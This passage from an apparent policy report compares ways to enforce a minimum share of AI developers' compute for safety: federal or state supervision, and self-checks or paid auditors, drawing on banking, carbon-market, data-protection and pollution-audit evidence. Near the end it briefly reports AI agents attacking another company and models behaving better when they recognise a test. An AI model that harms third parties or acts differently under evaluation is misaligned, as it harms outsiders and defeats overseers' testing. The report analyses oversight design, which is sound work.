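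| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's November outline | As in July, with more disclosure | As in July, with more audits | Not changed in published accounts | Stricter state laws survive |
| ARI's blueprint | Federal regulator | Federal examiners, later joined by private verifiers | Federal regulator | States may go above the federal level |
| Senate draft, September | A legal duty of care | Not settled in public | Federal government, which could block models | Overrides state AI laws |

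The main difference between ARI and the House's FRONTIER Act is who checks developers. ARI would start by stationing government examiners at each developer, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. Private verifiers could help only once the regulator had certified that enough good ones existed. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and the government would always do some of the examinations itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own verifier from the start. The act would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. ARI would remove that kind of protection once the public depended on verifiers' work.

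Neither plan specifies what probability of catastrophe is too high. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier that expected enormous benefits could accept an enormous risk.

ARI's blueprint comes closest to the compute accounts that Dean and Larsen want. Developers would report every quarter how far they had automated their AI research, including the share of compute that went to autonomous work in each of several categories. They would have to publish a summary for one category, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. The reports would leave out research done by people, so they could not show the full share of compute that a developer devotes to safety. But companies would have to sort some of their compute by purpose, with penalties for false statements, and a later rule setting a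 minimum share for safety could build on that.

The Senate's plans are the least certain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies. Such a duty would let a court judge afterwards whether a developer's safety spending had been reasonable, but no company would know the required amount in advance. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed a revived Senate safety bill, backed by Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, among the bills that nobody had formally introduced.

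### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can also specify in a law which state rules it displaces, even where a company could obey both the federal and state rules. Suppose Congress required developers to use at least 10 percent of their compute for safety and California required at least 15. California's rule would be displaced if Congress displaced all state rules on the subject, but it would remain in force if Congress displaced only weaker ones, which is known as floor preemption.

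Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them through Congress, an executive order and the courts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and cut off some broadband money for states whose laws his administration considers onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts both episodes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as the privacy group EPIC notes, but it can make one costly to keep. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

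The next attempt came in the House, where a draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The suspension would have covered laws on how companies build models, while states could still regulate how people use them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A state safety floor would almost certainly have been suspended, because it governs what a developer does before release.

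The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same draft, is narrower. Its July version would stop states from placing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A minimum for safety spending does not clearly fall into any of these areas, so a state might still be able to impose one. But the state could not require an outside audit to check compliance, so a company could meet the minimum by relabelling other spending as safety spending.

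On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with floor preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Under floor preemption, someone must decide which of two laws is more protective. That is easy when both set a percentage for the same thing, but harder when a federal law requires audits but no safety spending and a state requires 10 percent for safety but no audits. ARI's version handles this case better because federal compliance would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. No federal duty covers safety spending, so the state's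 10 percent requirement would stay in force.

### One federal rule or state powers

The technology industry argues for a single rule mainly on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The association's head, Matt Schruers, also objects to state laws with conflicting requirements, such as those that demand age checks but restrict the data needed to carry them out. He argues that small firms suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

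These complaints are reasonable for AI law in general but apply less to frontier safety. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue does not apply to small firms. The three state laws are also similar enough that a developer can probably use most of one framework for all of them. It would be a more serious problem if states required different percentages of compute for safety, because each developer has one pool of chips, but no state has proposed such a percentage.

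The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", mainly to stay ahead of China. It has opposed state laws even when its own party wrote them. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier safety bill. The bill had cleared a House committee unanimously and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

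Fiefia has since become one of the main defenders of state powers. He argues that states act because Congress has not, and that they give it working examples to copy. CSIS agrees that the state laws are useful tests for a federal one. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year suspension, warning that technology companies would use it in court to attack other state protections. Keith reports that he told a panel discussion on 1 December, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If AI progresses as fast as in Gan's scenario, the whole takeoff period would fit within the suspension.

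ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the July bill's preemption clause too, and said the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, leaving courts to resolve any direct conflicts.

The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than the argument suggests. Fiefia would leave risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. A rule on safety spending concerns risks that cross state lines, so even a defender of state powers could accept a federal spending requirement. The two sides disagree about whether states should lose their powers before that requirement exists. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have limited state powers without setting any spending requirement.

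Congress is unlikely to settle this soon. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will then hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats. They will be short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto from Trump. In September, Trump dismissed the developers' own calls to slow down.

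## Central rules enforced by states and national authorities in other sectors

If Congress set a minimum for safety spending, it could leave the states to check compliance. Governments already divide power this way over banks, carbon emissions and personal data. The record in all three gives some reason to expect local authorities to be lenient with companies that matter to the local economy. The best evidence in favor of local enforcement comes from an experiment with factory inspections in India, where local inspectors knew things that a fixed schedule didn't take into account.

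### American banks with two examiners

A bank in the United States can get its licence, called a charter, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors: the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Both apply the same rules. After each examination, examiners rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). A worse rating raises the price of the bank's deposit insurance and can stop it from opening branches or merging.

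Comparing the average ratings that state and federal examiners give would prove little about which are stricter, because a weak bank may pick the charter with the easier supervisor. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed supervisors in 2007 after its existing ones began to look harder at its property appraisals. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners give the same bank. Under a 1994 law, the two take turns examining most state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months, on a timetable that does not depend on how well the bank is doing. If the same bank keeps getting worse ratings from federal examiners, the difference must come from the examiners.

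Federal examiners were much stricter than state examiners. From 1996 to 2010 they made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore got worse in federal exams and partly recovered in state exams. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

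Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits when it was the federal examiner's turn, but their lending grew just as fast. Some began to adjust their accounts in the six months before a federal examination, so the ratings may understate how much the two kinds of examiner differ.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked for what made state examiners more lenient. Each row of the table shows the effect of a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how much something usually varies.

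| Difference between states or banks | Increase in the gap between state and federal ratings |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | about 50% |
| Larger bank | about 30% |
| Fewer state examiners who later get jobs in finance | about 25% |
| Slower growth in local house prices | about 20% |
| Less of the state's budget spent on training examiners | about 10% |

The state of the local economy had the largest effect on how lenient state examiners were. They were most lenient when a bank's closure would have hurt the economy most, which is also when banks are most likely to need a strict examiner. Examiners' training also had an effect, but the number of examiners per bank did not.

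Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation for leniency. Examiners in the most lenient states moved into finance less often than examiners elsewhere, but they should have moved more often if they were going easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. The researchers think the lenient states had weaker examiners, whom banks were less keen to hire, although they could measure this only roughly, from CVs posted online.

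The main doubt is whether the state examiners were too lenient or the federal ones too harsh. States with a wider gap had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's bailout money. A bank whose gap was one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to later end up in severe trouble. But a weak local economy could produce both lenient examiners and failing banks, and the paper acknowledges that these results do not prove cause and effect. The rotation also left out banks rated 3 or worse and the largest banks under the Federal Reserve. The evidence is therefore weakest for banks as large and locally important as a frontier developer might be.

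*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) builds on the finding that state examiners are more lenient, using the rotation to identify banks that happened to draw a strict examiner early in the financial crisis. Federal supervision does not guarantee strictness, however. Washington Mutual had two federal supervisors when it became the largest bank failure in US history, and a congressional investigation blamed much of the failure on their inconsistent oversight, which delayed action.

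Taking turns also weakened supervision overall. Before the rotation, state and federal examiners both oversaw state-chartered banks continuously. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar nationally chartered ones before and after the change, and found that the state-chartered banks got better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital once the rotation began. They saved some paperwork but faced the stricter examiner only half the time. If state and federal auditors took turns checking a developer's compute records, the developer could hold back its most doubtful classifications until the more lenient auditor's turn.

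### When the European Central Bank took over

In the euro area, national authorities supervised all banks until November 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) then took over supervision of about 130 of the largest, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities continued to supervise the smaller banks, and the same rules still applied to all banks.

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) uses this change to compare the two kinds of supervisor in Germany. It covers 43 banks, of which 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 did not. Many German companies borrow from several banks at once, so the researchers could compare how banks under different supervisors judged the risk of lending to the same company in the same quarter.

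Each bank uses its own model to calculate a risk weight for every loan, and the supervisor decides whether to accept the model. The risk weight determines how much capital the bank must hold. Suppose a bank lends €100 million at a risk weight of 50 percent and must hold capital equal to 10.5 percent of the weighted amount. It needs €5.25 million of capital. If the supervisor makes the bank raise the risk weight to 57.1 percent, the bank needs about €6 million.

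Haselmann and colleagues found an increase of that size, 7.1 percentage points, at the banks that moved to ECB supervision, compared with those that stayed under national supervision. Losses on the loans did not change, so the ECB was apparently demanding more capital for the same risk. When the researchers left out banks whose new supervisory teams still consisted mostly of national staff, the difference rose to 8.4 points.

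The German authorities had been especially lenient towards large banks. Before the change, the banks that later moved to the ECB had reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrowers, even though they lost slightly more on these loans. The difference disappeared under the ECB. Banks with heavy losses had received no special treatment, so Haselmann and colleagues doubt that the authorities were trying to protect the local economy. They suspect that officials acted out of self-interest, for example because they hoped for jobs at large banks. Their explanation conflicts with the American evidence on motives, but both studies found that local supervisors were easier on large banks.

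Central supervision had a drawback, because the ECB seemed to know less about the banks. It made banks more cautious in general but did not make them better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. The researchers scored how well each group's models picked out the borrowers that would default, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 for banks that stayed with the national authorities and fell from 0.63 to 0.61 for the larger banks under the ECB.

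Some of the risk also moved outside the ECB's supervision. Banks supervised by the ECB cut their lending to a given company by about 10 percent compared with banks under national supervision. The cuts were larger for risky borrowers, and the smaller banks came to hold almost all of the risky corporate bonds. Companies that had relied on the large banks lost some sales and employed fewer people.

A similar shift could happen in AI if the federal government closely supervised only the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would, and left smaller ones to the states. The shift would be more worrying in AI than in banking. A small bank usually does limited damage when it fails, and the authorities can close it fairly easily. But a small AI company with an efficient training method might build a model as dangerous as those of the largest developers.

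The main doubt about the German study is that the banks that moved to ECB supervision were larger than those that stayed, and something else may have affected large banks at the same time. The ECB also reviewed their loans just before it took over. The result holds when that period is excluded. It also holds in a comparison of similar banks under the ECB that differed slightly in how many supervisors came from abroad, though the effect there is only 2.2 points.

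Broader studies of the euro area mostly agree. *Centralised or Decentralised Banking Supervision* covers 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018 and finds that those under the ECB reduced their credit risk compared with those under national authorities. *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2017) finds that ECB-supervised banks also cut lending by more when the ECB took over, to shrink their balance sheets and strengthen their capital. *The Single Supervisory Mechanism*, with data up to 2021, finds that loan growth at these banks has been steadier and that other banks have benefited somewhat. The drop in lending may therefore have been partly an effect of the transition.

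### National caps in the EU carbon market

Since 2005, power stations and factories in the EU have needed an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They can buy and sell allowances, and the total number caps emissions. At first, each member state drew up a plan that set its own total and divided it among its companies, as Schleich, Betz and Rogge (2007) explain in *EU Emission Trading*. The European Commission reviewed the plans. Member states thus had more power than national authorities have in banking, because they set the total as well as applying it.

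A government had a reason to choose a high number of allowances. If allowances sold for €20, an extra million free allowances were worth €20 million to the country's companies. The extra emissions harmed the whole world, and the extra allowances lowered the price, which weakened the incentive to cut emissions everywhere in the EU.

After the first year, companies turned out to have more allowances than they needed. The table gives allowances and emissions for 2005 in millions of tonnes, using figures that Ellerman and Buchner (2006) compiled in *Over-Allocation or Abatement*. A negative surplus means that a country's companies had to obtain more allowances.

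| | Allowances | Emissions | Surplus, share of allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | 51% |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | 13% |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | 13% |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | 4% |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −4% |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −6% |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −18% |
| All 23 countries with data | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | 4% |

Traders had not expected this. When the first countries announced their figures in April 2006, the price of an allowance fell from €29.20 to €13.35 in four days.

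Local caps, poor data and a recession all contributed to the surplus over the market's first decade, so generous governments were only partly to blame.

A surplus of allowances does not prove that a cap was too high. Suppose a country's companies would have emitted 104 tonnes without the market and receive 100 allowances. If they cut emissions to 97 because of the carbon price, they have 3 allowances left over even though the cap was tight. Ellerman and Buchner would therefore call a surplus over-allocation only where companies received more allowances than they would have emitted without the market. They think Lithuania probably met this test, and the United Kingdom clearly did not. For most other countries, a mild winter, slow growth or real cuts in emissions could explain the difference between allowances and emissions.

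Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, estimated what each country would have emitted from 2005 to 2007 without the market. They concluded that some governments had given out too many allowances and others too few, and that companies had also made real cuts. Slides from the International Energy Agency (IEA) cite an estimate that power companies alone cut between 54 and 99 million tonnes in 2005 and 2006. The 2005 surplus was 81 million tonnes, so real cuts could account for a good part of it.

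Poor data explain the fall in allowance prices better than local caps do. The caps were public, but nobody knew how much companies were emitting until the first verified figures came out. A single EU cap would have been based on the same guesses. Local choice better explains the differences between countries, since a shared forecasting error would not have left Lithuania with twice the allowances it needed and Britain far short. High gas prices may also have contributed to Britain's shortage, because they can make power companies burn more coal.

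The Commission tried to tighten the national caps for the next phase, from 2008 to 2012. It ordered Poland to cut its proposed total by 26.7 percent and Estonia to cut its by 47.8 percent, according to *Commission exceeding its powers by imposing on two Member States a ceiling* (2012). Both countries sued and won in 2009. Allowance prices fell after the ruling, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Annuls Commission's Decision on Poland and Estonia NAPs*. In March 2012 the European Court of Justice (2012) confirmed that the Commission had exceeded its powers, because the law left the total to the member states. By then the phase had only nine months left. A regulator that lets developers or states propose their own safety shares would need clear legal power both to object to a bad number and to replace it.

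The recession that began in 2008 then cut industrial output, and emissions fell with it. Any cap set before the recession would have ended up too loose, whoever had chosen it. When the EU replaced the national caps with a single one in 2013, companies still held a large surplus from the previous phase, and allowances sold for only a few euros. Central control had ended the competition between governments to hand out allowances, but it could not correct a wrong forecast, so the EU later created a reserve that takes allowances off the market when the surplus is large.

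Fixed minimums for AI safety could go wrong in the same way. A government that relied on developers' own estimates of their compute might set a minimum that they already met. It would avoid this by collecting verified figures for a year before setting the minimum.

### Data protection led from one country

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, sets the same rules on personal data for every member state. A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main European office. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to its counterparts in other affected countries. If any of them object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the national authorities, settles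 the dispute.

The process has been slow. Ireland began investigating WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, in December 2018 and circulated a draft decision two years later, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, and the board told Ireland to reconsider. Ireland finally fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021.

Complaints about Facebook and Instagram took even longer. Privacy campaigners filed them on the day the regulation took effect. Ireland's draft decision accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising, but the board rejected that argument. Ireland fined Meta €390 million for the two services in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints were filed.

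Critics point out that Ireland depends on these companies for jobs and tax revenue. The delays also have more ordinary explanations. A small country's authority handles many of Europe's largest cases, national procedures differ, and other authorities often objected only once the draft was ready. Nobody can separate these causes as clearly as in the American banking study, because no second authority examines the same company under the same rules. The disputes that reach the board are not typical, so nobody can use them to judge how lenient Ireland is on average.

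In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up the procedure. From April 2027, the lead authority will have 15 months for most investigations and up to a year more for complex ones, and authorities will have to share the main issues with one another early on. The reform keeps the system of lead authorities, so if the problem is Ireland's dependence on the companies, deadlines will not solve it.

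Even 15 months would be too slow for a rule on compute, because a developer that broke the rule in the third month of Gan's 18-month takeoff period could finish before the authority issued a decision. The EU avoided relying on a single country for the most capable AI models by putting the Commission in charge of them.

### What an inspector knows that a schedule misses

The evidence so far favours central supervision, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) shows that it can have drawbacks. The researchers worked with a state environmental regulator in India that was supposed to inspect factories a minimum number of times a year but often fell short. They helped it reach the minimum for a randomly chosen group of plants. This doubled the rate of inspection, but the extra visits went to plants at random instead of those the regulator would have picked.

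In the experiment, plants with extra inspections were more than twice as likely to receive a citation for breaking pollution standards, but they complied only slightly better than the others. The regulator was also no more likely to find the extreme polluters, which emitted five times the standard and for which it saves its costly penalties. In an earlier version of the paper from 2014, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant only about half as much as one in the other group.

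When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it suspects of polluting. Half of all plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of how the regulator and the plants behave. In the model, the inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

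For example, if 5 of 100 plants cause most of the pollution, 100 inspections spread evenly will reach each of those 5 once. A regulator that correctly suspects those 5 can inspect each of them ten times and still have 50 inspections left for the other 95.

The evidence for this advantage comes partly from a simulation, and the study covers one regulator in one state. The regulator also had poor information, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. A central office might choose its targets just as well if it had reliable measurements from every plant.

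The Indian result and the banking studies concern different decisions, so they do not conflict. The Indian regulator used its local knowledge to decide where to inspect. State bank examiners had little choice about which bank to visit or when, and they judged what they found leniently. A government could let people close to the companies choose which ones to inspect and have someone more distant judge the findings.

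For AI developers, this could mean that auditors inside the company choose which projects to examine and a federal office decides whether a project counts as safety research. Dean and Larsen's plan to publish a random sample of projects would still be useful, because it gives the public an estimate that neither the company nor the auditor can influence. But like the random inspections in India, it would mostly turn up ordinary projects, and a developer that hid one important training experiment among thousands of legitimate ones would probably not be caught.

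### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Four conditions affect how well local enforcement works, though not all of them held in every sector.

| | Banks | Carbon market | Data protection | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can choose an easier authority | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Depends on the rule |
| The local economy depends on them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a few places |
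| There are few of them | No | No, about 10,000 sites | Few large ones | Yes |
| Expertise is scarce | Yes | Data were scarcer | Yes | Yes |

Companies that can move tend to look for lenient authorities. Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks opened in, or moved to, states with more lenient examiners. A frontier developer can rent chips almost anywhere, but would find it harder to move its researchers. If each state supervised the companies with headquarters there, as in data protection, a developer could choose a more lenient state by moving its head office. It could not avoid a state's rule this way if the rule covered every developer that served customers in the state.

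Dependence on a large employer is the condition that most clearly holds. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California collects income tax from their well-paid staff. If California's regulators behaved like the bank examiners, they would be most lenient in a downturn, when requiring a company to move chips out of products could lead to layoffs. California has nevertheless passed one of the strictest AI laws in the country, so dependence does not always stop a state from acting. But passing a law that requires companies to publish a framework is much easier than telling a local company that it has broken an expensive rule.

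A national government can have the same weakness. The United States is one jurisdiction among many, and it also wants its developers to succeed. If their spending on data centres supported much of the country's growth, federal regulators would be in the same position as a state examiner who supervises one very large bank. National governments gave in to the temptation to be lenient in the carbon market, and the ECB's record suggests that an authority above the national level might resist it better.

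The small number of developers weakens the case for local enforcement. India's regulator had to choose which of many plants to visit, but a federal agency could keep examiners at all of the five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Local knowledge would still matter inside each company, because each would run far more computing jobs than examiners could review. But with so few companies, researchers could not repeat the study of bank examiners. Even the German study had 43 banks, and a difference between two examiners at five developers might be due to chance.

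Expertise is probably scarcer in AI than in any of the other sectors. Every state would have to compete with the developers for people who can tell a safety experiment from a capability experiment. A single national office would need fewer of them, but it could also start out short of staff. Four months after it began supervising banks, the ECB asked for 117 more supervisors, according to an audit that Haselmann and colleagues cite. In the meantime, it staffed the teams for its smaller banks mostly with national officials. The increase in risk weights was larger when the researchers excluded those banks.

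The ECB's arrangement for supervising the largest banks is a possible model for AI. The head of each supervisory team must come from a different country than the bank, but people from the national authority who already know the bank work under the head. Similarly, a federal official could lead a team of state staff and technical experts at each AI developer. The official would need a job and a budget that did not depend on how well the developer did.

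## Checks by the developers themselves and by auditors they pay

For now, AI developers are checked mostly by their own staff and by outsiders they invite in. The table lists five arrangements, from the least to the most independent.

| Who checks | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | The company | The company | Boeing employees who approve aircraft designs for the US government |
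| An auditor the company hires | The company | The company | Pollution auditors at factories in Gujarat, India |
| An auditor assigned to the company | A regulator, or a random draw | A common fund | Reformed pollution audits in Gujarat |
| An industry body with legal powers | The body, under government supervision | Members, through fees | The body that polices US stockbrokers |
| A government inspector | The government | Taxpayers or licence fees | Inspectors at US nuclear plants |

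The order is only rough, because an industry body that its members control may be less independent than an auditor drawn by lot. Less independent checkers tend to see more, because a company shows its own staff things it would not show an inspector.

### Banks that measure their own risk

A spending rule could let each developer calculate its own safety share using a method the regulator has approved. Large banks already do this for the risk weights that determine how much capital they must hold, because they have more information about their borrowers than any standard formula uses.

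A bank also saves money when its model produces low risk weights. If a new version of the model lowers the average risk weight from 50 to 40 percent, the bank needs a fifth less capital for the same loans. The large German banks that Haselmann and colleagues studied may have understated their risks to save capital, since their risk weights were low even though their losses were not.

One of regulators' two main defences is to compare a bank's forecasts with what happens later. Under international rules from 1996, a bank that used its own model for trading losses had to name a daily loss that it expected to exceed on only 1 day in 100. If the model was accurate, losses should exceed that figure on about 2.5 days out of 250 trading days. The chance of ten or more such days was less than one in a thousand, so a bank with that many had to hold a third more capital against trading losses.

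This test works because trading produces a result every day. Loans default much less often, so a model that understates their risk can go unnoticed for years. An AI catastrophe would be rarer still, so nobody could use this test to check a developer's claim that it had kept its monthly risk below 1 percent. A claim about safety compute is easier to check, because someone else can review the same jobs.

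The other defence limits how far a bank's own model can depart from a standard formula. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed that a bank's risk-weighted total should be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard formula gives. A safety floor could use a similar limit. For example, the regulator could count the compute used by teams that do only safety research, and let a developer's own count exceed that figure by at most a quarter. In Dean and Larsen's example, dedicated safety research takes 4 percent of all compute, but the company could claim 14.4 percent by adding misuse classifiers and mixed research. The limit would cap its claim at 5 percent. It would also be unfair to a company that did most of its safety work outside dedicated teams.

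### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role when the company developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people. Boeing had chosen the Boeing employees itself since 2009, and they reported to its managers.

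The 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure.

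Delegation was only part of the problem, because the FAA itself made some of the decisions that let the aircraft fly, and a larger FAA staff would still have needed Boeing to report the change. But the employees who were supposed to look after the FAA's interests depended on Boeing for their careers.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now has to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it assigns its own advisers to these employees. It can fine managers who interfere with the employees' work. Manufacturers also have to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

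These changes helped but did not remove the pressure. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation against these employees harder, though still possible. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. In response, the FAA sent more inspectors into the factories and limited how many of the aircraft Boeing could build each month, which it could do only because it had kept powers of its own.

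An employee who classifies a developer's compute would be in a similar position. If she decides that a large experiment is capability research, her own managers may have to cancel it. A regulator could approve her appointment and require the company to get permission before moving or dismissing her.

### Why regulators delegate anyway

The FAA could not have reviewed the 737 MAX with fewer than 50 people. Most engineers who understand a new aircraft work for the company building it, and most researchers who understand a new AI model work for its developer. Frontier developers also pay far more than a government can.

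Insiders can also classify experiments faster. Someone on the research team can do it on the day an experiment starts, while an inspector has to get clearance, find the code and ask what it is for. A rule that made researchers wait for an inspector's approval would slow safety experiments as well as other experiments.

Some problems can be seen only from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which an outsider cannot learn from the model alone.

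Inside access matters even more for a spending rule, because the rule covers how researchers use their chips rather than the finished model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish, so the public would have little information with which to catch relabelling. But access helps a regulator only if the people who have it can safely report what they find. Boeing's employees had full access, and the FAA still missed a crucial change.

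### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors independent of the companies they check comes from Gujarat, one of India's fastest-growing industrial states. Its environmental regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, many of which must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The regulator agreed to test a different system for a study by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*.

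The regulator, the auditors and the plants had all told the researchers that nobody could trust the existing reports. An audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggested that some auditors never took them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A randomly chosen 233 of them moved to the new system, and the others went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the 233 plants, the researchers made four changes:

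- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent outside technical staff to repeat the measurements after a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, they added a bonus for accurate reports.

The researchers also measured pollution at plants in the old system to check those auditors' reports. The reports clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates, the dust and soot from chimneys, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not.

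About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that emissions at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The same project also tested extra government inspections, which achieved less. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because several steps still remained between an inspection and any punishment.

An example with invented numbers shows why the changes work better together. Suppose an auditor charges $1,000 a year, and a plant that gets a bad report will hire someone else, which costs the auditor five years of fees. Making up the readings also saves $200 of fieldwork. A false report is then worth $5,200 to the auditor. If repeat measurements catch one false report in five, the penalty has to exceed $26,000 to deter lying. Once the plant can neither choose nor pay the auditor, a false report saves only the $200, and a penalty of just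 over $1,000 is enough. Losing the bonus when caught lying can serve as that penalty.

The experiment made all these changes to the same plants, so it cannot show how much each one achieved alone. Pollution also has a true value that a second person can measure, but when auditors classify AI experiments, a bonus for accuracy would be a bonus for agreeing with whoever repeats the work. That would encourage careful auditing if safety research were clearly defined, but under a vague definition auditors would learn to guess what the second auditor would say.

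A random draw also does less to keep auditors independent when there are only a few developers. An auditor in Gujarat who upset one plant had hundreds of others to work for, but an AI auditor who upsets a developer may be assigned to it again in the next draw, and may need its cooperation for other research.

### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called it a great idea and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. In the same article, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that such audits would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the commitments were firm and public.

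Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI. The description of METR's terms comes from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
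|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed questions, models and periods |
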